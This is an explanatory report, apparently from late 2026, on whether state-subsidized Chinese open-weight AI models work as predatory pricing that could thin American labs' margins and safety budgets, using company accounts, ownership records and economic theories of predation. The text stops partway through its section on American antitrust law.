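# State-subsidized open-weight AI models and the incentive to invest in safety

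## What are open-weight models, and why might free ones affect safety spending?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some of them supported by the Chinese state. The leading American companies keep their best models private and charge for access. Economists call a similar practice in other industries predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts losses on low prices to weaken or drive out rivals and hopes for higher profits later. If free models work this way, they could leave American companies with less money to make their systems safe, or push those companies into government ownership.

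### How companies make, run and sell a model

A large language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a collection of numbers called weights or parameters. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a training algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers while the model takes in vast amounts of text, until it can predict and generate language. A developer pays for this training once per model, and the cost is high. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the Paris company Mistral trained its Large 4 model over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, or nearly six million processor-hours.

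Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia processors. A company that only wants to run the model can therefore start with a thousandth as many processors as Mistral needed to create it, and add more as customers arrive.

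A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to the model. Customers subscribe to an app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. For example, the Chinese technology group Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens that customers send to its Qwen4-Max model and $4.50 per million that the model produces, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The developer sets the price and controls the service that handles every request.

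Publishing the weights ends that control. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the developer's own app or API. Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, would also require the training data and code, which few developers release. Any company with enough processors can host an open-weight model by installing the weights on its own machines and selling tokens to its own customers. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 counted more than ten companies offering Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI (*Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*). Many of them, such as Together AI and DigitalOcean, run it on their own hardware and pay the cost of every request.

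Whether the developer earns anything from this use depends on the licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, distributes its V4.1-Flash model under the MIT licence, a short permissive text, so a host can sell access to the model and owe DeepSeek nothing. Moonshot, by contrast, requires a commercial agreement from any company that sells models as a service once its group revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. 华尔街见闻 reported early talks in which Moonshot sought up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. *免费的代价*, from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, describes Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax as turning open licences into a way to collect fees, so open-weight models are increasingly free for everyone except large hosts.

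Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights for free. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets such a company draw on processors that others have already bought. Openness also attracts investment and talent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, and Alibaba can hope that users of its free models will rent its cloud computers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) offers five explanations, including cheap training, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), geopolitical prestige, and a drive to undermine the revenue of American labs. Of these three, only the last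 resembles predation, and a developer could have all three motives at once.

### Who releases what in late 2026

The leading closed developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models but offer their strongest ones only through paid services.

In China, by contrast, most labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for access to their high-end products, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The four best-known developers have quite different owners. Alibaba is a listed company with a large cloud business, the hedge fund High-Flyer finances DeepSeek, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and is the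 only one of the four for which Meinhardt and colleagues list state entities among the funders.

The four also differ in how open they are. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model*, 2026). In November it kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, which it had not done with earlier flagships, but Moonshot released the weights of its own flagship that month (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Government policy may reduce the supply of open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

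Open releases from elsewhere have become stronger. Amazon launched Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office tasks, on December 1 (Amazon, 2026). Its licence has the same $20 million threshold for hosts as Moonshot's, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) called Reflection's Beam the strongest American open model under a permissive licence as of October.

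| Developer | Country | Recent leading model | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Amazon |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 series | Closed; separate open family | Amazon, Scientific American |
| Google | US | Gemini series | Closed; separate open family | Scientific American |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed; some smaller Qwen models open | Stan, Deccan Chronicle |
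| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | Open, MIT licence | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | TechNode |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | Open | Amazon |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Open; large hosts need an agreement | The Rundown AI |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Open | Stanciuc |

The price pressure that open-weight models put on closed labs depends on how well they can replace closed models. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capabilities of an American model for a fraction of the cost. Amazon's launch figures suggest that the gap varies widely by task. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 75.2 percent. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, Kimi solved 13.1 percent, Ergo 20.5 percent and Fable 72.6 percent. Amazon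 was promoting Ergo, so it had no reason to exaggerate Fable's lead over it. Price pressure should therefore be strong for ordinary coding work and much weaker for long autonomous projects.

### Margins, research and safety

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before a company pays for research and training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free rival forces a lab to cut its prices by a quarter:

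- Before: customers pay $100, serving them costs $40, and $60 is left, a gross margin of 60 percent.
- After: customers pay $75, serving them still costs $40, and $35 is left, a gross margin of 47 percent.

The price fell by 25 percent, but the money available for research, training and safety fell by 42 percent. If the lower price doubled the number of requests, the lab would collect $150, spend $80 and keep $70, which is more than it kept before the price cut, although its margin would still be 47 percent. Evidence of a thinner margin therefore does not establish that the budget is smaller, or the reverse.

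Low prices can also come from low costs. DeepSeek (2026) attributed a September price cut to its model's design, which activates only 8 to 16 billion of 552 billion parameters at a time. Brand and Lambert cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90 percent on token sales. If that is close to right, DeepSeek's API price is many times the cost of inference, though the estimate excludes training costs.

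In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, an early statement of the worry about free models, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, the startup owner bturtel compares them to subsidized Chinese manufacturing. Subsidies let Chinese factories sell at low prices, often at a loss. China came to produce 80 percent of the solar supply chain and over 70 percent of electric vehicles, while the United States lost factories and the skills and supplier networks they had sustained. Free models could do something similar to AI. As American hosts compete to serve Chinese weights as cheaply as possible, the closed labs lose pricing power, and investors have less reason to spend billions on a model when a free equivalent may appear the next day. bturtel thinks Chinese labs would survive such a price war more easily because they depend less on the prospect of profit to raise money.

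bturtel is candid about the weak points. The releases might only be meant to spread AI within China, or to answer American restrictions on chip exports. Several American technology companies have large unrelated revenues and could fund AI for years on thin or negative margins. There is also a disanalogy with factories. A customer can often switch models by changing one setting in a program, which makes undercutting easy but would also make it hard for the winner of a price war to raise prices afterwards. The essay contains no data on the labs' prices or profits, so its central economic claim, that American prices would have been higher without Chinese models, is a plausible guess. And bturtel's concern is investment in research and development. Safety budgets and nationalization do not come up.

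How research budgets affect safety depends on which safety work a lab could drop. Discretionary safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a lab gives to safety beyond what law, contracts or a working product require. Much safety work falls outside this definition. For example, Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cybersecurity requests on average and still handles legitimate defensive work. A company that sells to security firms and governments needs guardrails like these to make sales, so it would pay for them even in a bad year. It would also keep paying for tests required by law. A lab under financial pressure could more easily drop research into the risks of future models, or the extra weeks of testing that delay a launch.

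In practice, safety work is hard to separate from product development. Mistral held back Large 4's weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tried the model. During those weeks, Mistral also trained the model further, which raised its score on one coding test from 28 to 41 percent. The delay could therefore be counted as a safety expense or a product development expense.

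### The causal chain

The full worry has five links.

1. **State support.** Chinese public bodies lower the costs of some AI developers, through money, computing power or a favourable policy environment.
2. **Free release.** Those developers publish the weights of strong models, which they could not otherwise afford to do on the same scale.
3. **Lower prices for closed models.** Customers gain a cheap substitute, and the closed labs must cut prices or lose business. At the extreme this is commoditization, in which products become interchangeable and sellers compete mainly on price.
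4. **Thinner margins.** Prices fall faster than the cost of inference, so the closed labs keep less of each dollar of revenue.
5. **Less safety spending, or state takeover.** The labs cut discretionary safety spending, or a government that is unwilling to see them fail nationalizes them, meaning that it takes ownership. A partial stake, or legal command over a company that stays private, would be a milder outcome.

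The opposing view is that cheap models mainly spread useful capability to people and firms that could not otherwise afford it. On this view, labs would keep investing in safety as before, because their reasons for doing so, such as liability, reputation, customers' demands and fear of a catastrophe, do not depend on token prices.

If each of the five links in this chain had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. Some links could also hold even if others failed. Amazon and Mistral publish weights without help from Beijing, so free models could put financial pressure on closed labs even if Chinese state support turned out to be trivial. In that case, subsidies would not be the cause of the pressure, and a remedy aimed at subsidies would not relieve it. The last link depends least on anything particular to open weights.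 A lab with less money has to decide what to cut, and it could cut salaries, marketing or the next training run before cutting safety spending.

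## How much state money stands behind the free models?

Chinese governments support AI at many levels, from chip factories to start-ups' cloud computing bills, and the largest known sums go to chips. MERICS (2025), a Berlin institute that studies China, found that developers of models and applications receive less direct state support than chipmakers and benefit mainly from a favourable environment. The subsidy to any one lab could therefore be small even if the national total is very large.

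### How support reaches a developer

Kotasthane and colleagues put China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, about three times what the American CHIPS Act allocated. The third round of the national chip fund alone raised $47.5 billion in 2024. This money helps model developers only if it leads to better or cheaper chips, and so far the benefit is doubtful. Huawei's Ascend processors deliver about 60 percent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, and American export controls raise the cost of training by pushing Chinese labs towards them. Part of the chip subsidy therefore offsets a disadvantage that American labs do not have.

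Computing vouchers are more direct. A provincial government pays part of a lab's bill for renting processors from a cloud company. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, these vouchers cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model.

Cheap electricity lowers the computing bill indirectly, because the data centre's owner can charge less. The effect is probably small. For illustration, if a processor and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and renting the processor costs $2 an hour, power accounts for 12 cents of the $2. Halving the electricity price would then cut the cost of computing by 3 percent.

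The state also makes capital cheaper. Capital controls keep Chinese households' savings inside a state-dominated banking system, which lets favoured borrowers get cheap loans. Economists call this financial repression. Government guidance funds invest public money in favoured industries in exchange for shares. Cheap capital lets a company make losses for longer before it has to raise prices, though it doesn't reduce the cost of a training run.

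### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish audited annual accounts. Zhipu's appear in the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, its legal name. Its latest half-year figures come from The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). MiniMax's figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

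| Company and period | Revenue | Net loss | Research and development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | RMB 724 million | RMB 4,718 million | RMB 3,180 million | Knowledge Atlas Technology |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | RMB 954 million | RMB 2.0 billion | RMB 2.1 billion | The Standard |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | $1,872 million | $253 million | MiniMax, Jiemian |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | $358 million | $297 million | MiniMax |

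About $1.59 billion of MiniMax's 2025 loss was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of investors' preferred shares. Without such items, the company lost $250 million. Research caused most of the remaining losses at both MiniMax and Zhipu. Both companies charged customers more than the direct cost of serving them. Zhipu's gross margin was 41 percent in 2025, and MiniMax's was 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

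Government grants are small in these accounts. At the end of 2025, MiniMax had $2.3 million of grants on its balance sheet that it had not yet counted as income, equal to 0.9 percent of its research spending for the year. Zhipu's entire "other income", where companies often report grants and interest, was RMB 14.8 million, or 0.5 percent of its research spending. Zhipu also held RMB 180 million of deferred income, which is money received but not yet earned, and is where companies usually record grants paid in advance. If all of it were grants, it would equal 5.7 percent of a year's research spending.

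These percentages could be too low. MiniMax deducts a grant from the expense it pays for, so a $10 million voucher would lower the company's reported research spending by $10 million and not appear as state support. In 2025, MiniMax spent $194 million of its research budget on items other than staff and depreciation, presumably much of it on rented processors. Vouchers for 20 to 50 percent of that sum would be worth $39 million to $97 million, or 15 to 38 percent of the research budget. The upper figure is close to the maximum, since it assumes that every item qualified and that no voucher programme ran out of money.

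Tax relief is worth little to companies that make losses. China taxes profits at 25 percent, but qualifying technology companies, including two MiniMax subsidiaries, pay 15 percent. Companies can also deduct more than they spent on research. MiniMax calculated that this extra deduction was worth $9.9 million in 2025, about 4 percent of its research spending. It owed no tax that year, so the deduction only added to losses that it may set against future profits.

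Cheap loans could matter more in future. Zhipu owed banks RMB 690 million at the end of 2025. If state influence had lowered its interest rate by five percentage points, a generous discount, it would save RMB 34 million a year, or 1 percent of its 2025 research spending. But Zhipu had another RMB 5.2 billion of unused bank credit, seven times its annual revenue. If it borrowed all of that at the same discount, it would save about RMB 260 million a year, or 8 percent of that research spending.

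Investors have supplied far more money than any of these channels. Zhipu raised about RMB 4.5 billion from its Hong Kong listing and plans to raise RMB 15 billion more in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). In one week of July 2026, MiniMax sold shares and convertible bonds for HK$16 billion (roughly $2 billion), more than 800 times the grants on its balance sheet.

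### State shareholders

Some of the investors are state entities. Meinhardt and colleagues had listed such entities among the funders of Zhipu but not of DeepSeek or Moonshot. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced each shareholder in Chinese corporate filings to its ultimate owners and found that all three companies had some state ownership by August 2026.

The Chinese state holds only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, through a national AI fund that invested in June 2026. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6 percent. The fund is reportedly the only outside investor with voting shares, which may give Beijing some influence over the company, but its money came too late to pay for the models that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025.

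Moonshot has much more state capital. WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent of its Beijing company, though none of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body. The national pension fund has the largest of these stakes, at 7.4 percent, and district offices have the smallest, at 0.1 percent each. WireScreen counts guidance funds separately, at 3.6 percent. At Zhipu, government bodies hold 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University holds 3.5 percent.

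A state shareholding is a subsidy only to the extent that the state accepts worse terms than a private investor would. A pension fund that put money into a venture fund, which then bought Moonshot shares, may have wanted only a good return. A city government that hoped to attract an AI company might have paid more for the company's shares than a private investor would, and the excess would be a subsidy. The ownership records identify the shareholders, but telling these cases apart would require the price and conditions of each purchase.

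### The House joint report

American legislators have made a much stronger claim. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had announced the investigation that spring (Lokmat Times, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks*, 2026). In the report's foreword, they say the top Chinese labs can keep losing large sums because of state support: public funds invest in them, state-owned companies hold their shares, and they get computing power below cost. One of the report's five findings is that open-weight release is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent.

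The accounts and ownership records support parts of the chairmen's claim. The losses are heavy, and state bodies own shares. But the chairmen's sentence gives no figure for any of the three kinds of support, and private investors could have covered the losses in the two sets of public accounts without state help. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies know why they chose Chinese models but have no special knowledge of what Beijing spends. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

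The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for open-source AI that carries weight abroad. Academics at a state institution have described the strategy as cheap technology exports plus "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that users would find it hard to leave. These statements show that officials see an advantage in free models, but not that officials caused the releases. The USCC leaves open whether China's approach reflects a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity, such as the shortage of advanced chips. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told the select committee that Chinese policymakers support every layer of AI, from chips to applications, but are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

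### Other reasons why Chinese models are cheap

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the subsidy theory to explain. Liang funded the lab through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in its breakthrough. DeepSeek reported that its R1 reasoning model cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. That figure is a poor guide to current costs, since Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

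Efficient design accounts for part of the low cost. DeepSeek uses a technique called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of a model at a time. This reduces the computation that the developer pays for in training and every host pays for in inference. Chip restrictions gave Chinese labs a strong reason to develop such methods.

Distillation saves money at an earlier stage, because the developer needs fewer of the costly experiments that produced the stronger model. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Technical evidence also points to distillation. K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and one study found that an earlier Kimi model resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its use of software tools more closely than some Claude models resembled each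 other. Neither observation shows how much Moonshot saved. The House committees likewise concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that they are right, American labs rather than Chinese taxpayers paid part of the development cost.

Chinese labs also study and reuse one another's open models, which saves them from repeating work that closed American labs each pay for separately. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compared this to a study group. He said Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and produce models 90 to 95 percent as capable. Lee has an interest in making Chinese companies look good, but even if he were wrong by a factor of two, the gap in spending would be large.

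Competition then pushes developers to pass the savings on to customers. By early 2026 developers had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. Zhipu's domestic competitors include Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, according to The Standard. But some prices have risen. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent in February 2026, and by the time it published its annual results it had raised its API prices by 83 percent from the end of 2025, because demand exceeded its supply of computing power.

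### Five explanations for open release

Low costs explain how a company can afford to release a model, but not why it would give the weights away. Kotasthane and colleagues discuss five possible reasons. Only some of them require a subsidy, and only some require anyone to have an aim beyond ordinary competition.

| Explanation | Does it need a subsidy? | Does it need a deliberate aim? |
|---|---|---|
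| Training is cheap | No | No |
| Open models bring China prestige | No | Yes, to gain influence |
| Free models undermine American labs' revenue | Only if the developer cannot carry the losses itself | Yes, to weaken rivals |
| State-directed capital absorbs the cost | Yes | No, overinvestment is enough |
| Free models increase demand for cloud computing, energy and hardware | No | Yes, to sell other products |

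Only the fourth explanation requires a subsidy, and only the third requires an intention to weaken rivals. Free models would be a state-funded attack on American labs only if both explanations were true. Kotasthane and colleagues compare the fourth to solar panels and electric vehicles, where official encouragement and cheap capital led too many companies to build too much capacity, and prices collapsed without any official having to plan it. They also point out that the first and fourth explanations start from opposite assumptions, since a model that costs little to train needs little help. Both could still be partly true if efficient methods lowered the cost and cheap capital covered the rest.

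The fifth explanation fits Alibaba much better than Moonshot or DeepSeek. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent year on year in the September 2025 quarter, partly because developers who built on free Qwen models rented Alibaba's computers. A developer without a large cloud business gets no such return. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that openly releasing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were more likely to do it. After Moonshot began to publish its weights, he attributed the decision partly to a belief in open technology and partly to market strategy, since start-ups could build specialized products on Kimi.

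A sixth possible explanation is that labs are short of computing power and rely on other companies' processors. This requires neither a subsidy nor hostile intent. Kotasthane and colleagues reject it as a main cause, arguing that China has spare capacity for inference and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power, was also the most prolific publisher of open weights. Their paper appeared in August 2026, and later events weaken the argument. Alibaba kept its next flagship closed in November, while Moonshot, which had run out of capacity in July, published the weights of its own. Zhipu has reported a shortage of computing power since February. Two or three companies are a small sample, but the pattern now looks more like what a shortage would produce.

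### Public open models outside China

Governments outside China also pay for open models. In Switzerland, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and released it in 2025, along with its training data and code. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which has released its Falcon models since 2023. South Korea's science ministry has selected domestic teams to build "sovereign" models, which the country controls itself, and gives the teams access to processors and data.

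Public money covers a much larger share of costs for Apertus than visible grants do for Zhipu or MiniMax, yet critics of Chinese models do not usually call Apertus predatory. This is partly because Apertus is too weak to take many customers from Anthropic or OpenAI, and partly because Switzerland has no leading commercial lab that would gain if American ones withdrew. The Emirati and Korean programmes are closer to the Chinese case, because both governments want national influence or independence in AI. A subsidy alone is therefore a poor test of predation, which also depends on market power, intent and how the law treats prices below cost.

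### How much of the price gap could subsidy explain?

The amount of state money behind a free model depends first on who runs it. When an American company hosts Kimi on its own processors, it pays American prices for electricity and hardware, and Chinese vouchers do not reduce the cost of each request. The host can charge less than a closed lab because the model is efficient and the host did not pay to train it. Chinese subsidies affect this price only if the model would not exist, or would be worse, without them.

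Subsidies can lower the price directly when the Chinese developer serves the customer itself. Suppose, again for illustration, that it charges $1 for work that costs $5 from an American lab, and that it passes every subsidy on to customers. If subsidies covered 5 percent of its costs, roughly the share that the visible grants could reach at Zhipu, the price without them would be $1.05, and they would account for about 1 percent of the $4 gap. At 38 percent, the ceiling for vouchers at MiniMax, the price without subsidies would be $1.61, and they would account for 15 percent of the gap. Even if the state paid half of the developer's costs, the price without subsidies would be $2, and three quarters of the gap would remain.

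Losses could explain considerably more of the price gap. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's costs, excluding share-based pay and one-off items, were about $410 million, or 3.5 times its revenue. To break even on the same sales, it would have had to charge $3.50 instead of $1 in this example, which would close more than 60 percent of the gap. This comparison is rough, because fast-growing companies often spend on research well ahead of their sales, and the American lab's price may not cover its full costs either.

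How much of the gap counts as subsidy therefore depends mostly on why investors fund such losses. The low prices are an ordinary commercial bet if investors expect to profit, but if state-backed funds and banks are accepting terms that private investors would refuse, part of the loss is a subsidy, even though it never appears as a grant. The public figures are weakest on this point. Moonshot, which has the largest traced state holding of the three labs, is a private company without published accounts, and the terms on which its state-linked shareholders invested are not public.

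## When is a low price predatory, and does a free model qualify?

Competition is supposed to lower prices, so economists need a way to tell predatory prices from other low prices. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan define a predatory price in *Predatory Pricing* as one that maximizes profit only because it excludes rivals or otherwise weakens competition. Losses alone do not meet this definition. MiniMax sells far below its total costs, but if investors would back the same prices even with every competitor still in business, the prices are an expensive bet on growth and are not predatory.

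### McGee's argument that predation does not pay

The classic example of predation was John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which by popular account cut prices in one local market after another until its competitors failed. In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) reviewed the record of the 1911 case against the company and found little evidence for the story. Standard had built its monopoly by buying its rivals, including 123 refineries.

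McGee also argued that a predator would do better to buy its rivals than to undercut them. To push the price down, it has to serve the customers it takes from rivals, and it loses money on each of them. With 75 percent of the market and the same unit costs as everyone else, it would lose three times as much as all its rivals together. If it bought the rivals instead, its monopoly profits would start at once. Even if it won the price war, someone could reopen its rivals' plants as soon as prices rose.

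Free weights weaken part of this argument. A lab that publishes a model does not have to serve the customers who switch to it, because other companies can host it. The developer loses only the cost of training and the revenue it could have earned by charging. A closed lab could therefore lose billions in sales to a model that cost an estimated $200 million to train. Buying the rival instead is not realistic, since the US government can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

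McGee's point that capacity survives a firm's failure is more convincing. If Anthropic failed, another American company could take over its models, computing contracts and researchers. McGee thought a monopolist would find it especially hard to keep skilled staff out of the market.

### How predation could still pay

McGee looked at one price war at a time, but a company that operates in many markets might fight in the first to scare entrants away from the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this idea has a surprising flaw. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain it with a chain store that faces one possible entrant in each of several towns:

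- An entrant that stays out earns 0, and the store earns more than 1.
- If the entrant comes in and the store shares the market, the entrant earns *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the store earns 0.
- If the store fights, the entrant earns *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the store earns −1.

In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it would share the market. The entrant foresees this and enters. A fight in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights.

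Kreps and Wilson then assumed that entrants see a small chance that the store actually benefits from fighting. An ordinary store can exploit this belief by fighting early on. With *n* towns left, an entrant stays out if it puts the chance of facing a tough store above *b* to the power *n*. Suppose that *b* is one half and entrants initially put that chance at 10 percent. The threshold is 6.25 percent with four towns left and 12.5 percent with three, so nobody enters until only three towns remain, which protects the first 17 towns in a chain of 20.

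Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, obtained a similar result and pointed out that a predator succeeds if it pushes an entrant's expected return below what the entrant could earn elsewhere, even if it drives no one out. AI investors who have watched free models catch up with several expensive ones may likewise decline to fund another expensive model.

The chain store fights to protect monopoly profits in its other towns, but the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such profits. Investors would be just as discouraged if the labs released weights for prestige or because they were short of processors, so a fall in investment would be poor evidence of predation.

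Lenders may not support an efficient company through a price war, although McGee assumed they would. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) start from the fact that investors often discipline managers by threatening to cut off funds after poor results. This gives a rival a reason to make the company's results poor. Investors could deter the rival by promising to be more patient, but then their own managers would have less to fear from performing badly. Bolton and colleagues explain that a bank may see profits fall without knowing whether predation or bad management is to blame. Even if the bank recognized predation, it could not write an enforceable loan contract with terms that depended on whether predation had occurred.

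Of the three theories, this one comes closest to the worry about American labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors. But it works best when the predator has more money than its victim. Peter Burns, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, puts the combined valuations of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the trillions of dollars. The Chinese lab MiniMax raised about $2 billion in a large funding round in July. A Chinese lab could outlast the American ones only if the state or a very rich parent company covered its losses for years.

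Low prices can also be a way to learn. In many industries the cost of production falls with experience, so a company may sell at a loss today to become more efficient tomorrow. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separate this motive from the wish to hold a rival back. Let *U*(own, rival) be the value of a company's future, given its own experience and its rival's. Then:

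- advantage-building motive = *U*(own + 1, rival) − *U*(own, rival)
- advantage-denying motive = *U*(own, rival) − *U*(own, rival + 1)

For example, a company's future might be worth $100 now, $130 if it wins the next sale and $80 if its rival does. The building motive is $30 and the denying motive is $20. If the rival would otherwise get the sale, the company should price as if the sale cost $50 less to make.

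Learning and predation can both include the hope that the rival will leave the market, and there is no single correct way to separate the two motives. Simulations by Besanko and colleagues often produced very low prices followed by weaker competition, even though they left out reputation and financial constraints. The same market could often settle into a milder pattern too, depending on what the companies expected of each other. When the simulated companies had to ignore their predatory motives, broadly defined, later customers gained from more competition, but early customers often lost the benefit of the price war.

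A lab may not learn much from giving weights away, because it can see how customers use its own hosted service but little of what happens on other people's computers. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that openness does not help improve the base model. According to Kotasthane and colleagues' summary of its report, however, the USCC expects Chinese models in factories and robots to generate data that improves later models. The advantage-denying effect is easier to see, because a customer who switches to Moonshot's Kimi takes revenue and experience away from an American lab. It is much harder to establish whether Moonshot wants that effect or merely accepts it.

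### Companies that want more than profit

All these theories assume that the predator ultimately wants to make money, but a state-owned company may not. Sappington and Sidak, in *Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators?*, review a book by the economist John Lott, who thinks predation is implausible for private companies but plausible for public ones. Lott examined 85 companies sued for predation. Their managers' pay depended more on short-term profit than other managers' pay did, which is odd if those companies were sacrificing profit. Sappington and Sidak doubt that this settles the matter, partly because a predator might avoid contracts that pay managers more when profits fall, since a plaintiff could use them as evidence. They find Lott more convincing on public enterprises.

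*Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* shows that a public enterprise that cares less about profit can have a stronger incentive to price below marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Suppose a customer pays $4 and costs $5 to serve. A profit-seeking company would refuse the sale unless it expected some later gain. But if a public enterprise's managers value each additional customer at $2, for the sake of size or influence, they will accept the loss year after year, even if no rival leaves and the price never rises.

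In 2001 the European Commission found that Deutsche Post had used profits from its letter monopoly to sell parcel delivery below cost, as Sappington and Sidak recount. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, government companies can often raise capital cheaply because lenders expect the state to support them, and their managers like to run large organizations.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not public enterprises in this sense, because the state holds only minority stakes. But private owners can also want things other than profit. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that open source was more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one and that contributing to it earned respect. If he meant it, DeepSeek could keep giving models away indefinitely without state direction or any plan to raise prices. American labs would face the same pressure as from a predator, but courts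 would struggle to find a predatory scheme.

### American law

American judges once protected small companies from almost any aggressive price cut by a large one. That changed in 1975, when the Harvard law professors Areeda and Turner published an article proposing a cost test. In principle, their test treated a price as predatory if it was below short-run marginal cost. Because marginal cost is hard to measure, they used average variable cost instead, which is the cost per unit without fixed items such as buildings. According to Bolton and colleagues, plaintiffs won 77 percent of reported cases in the earlier period and 8 percent in the seven years after the article.

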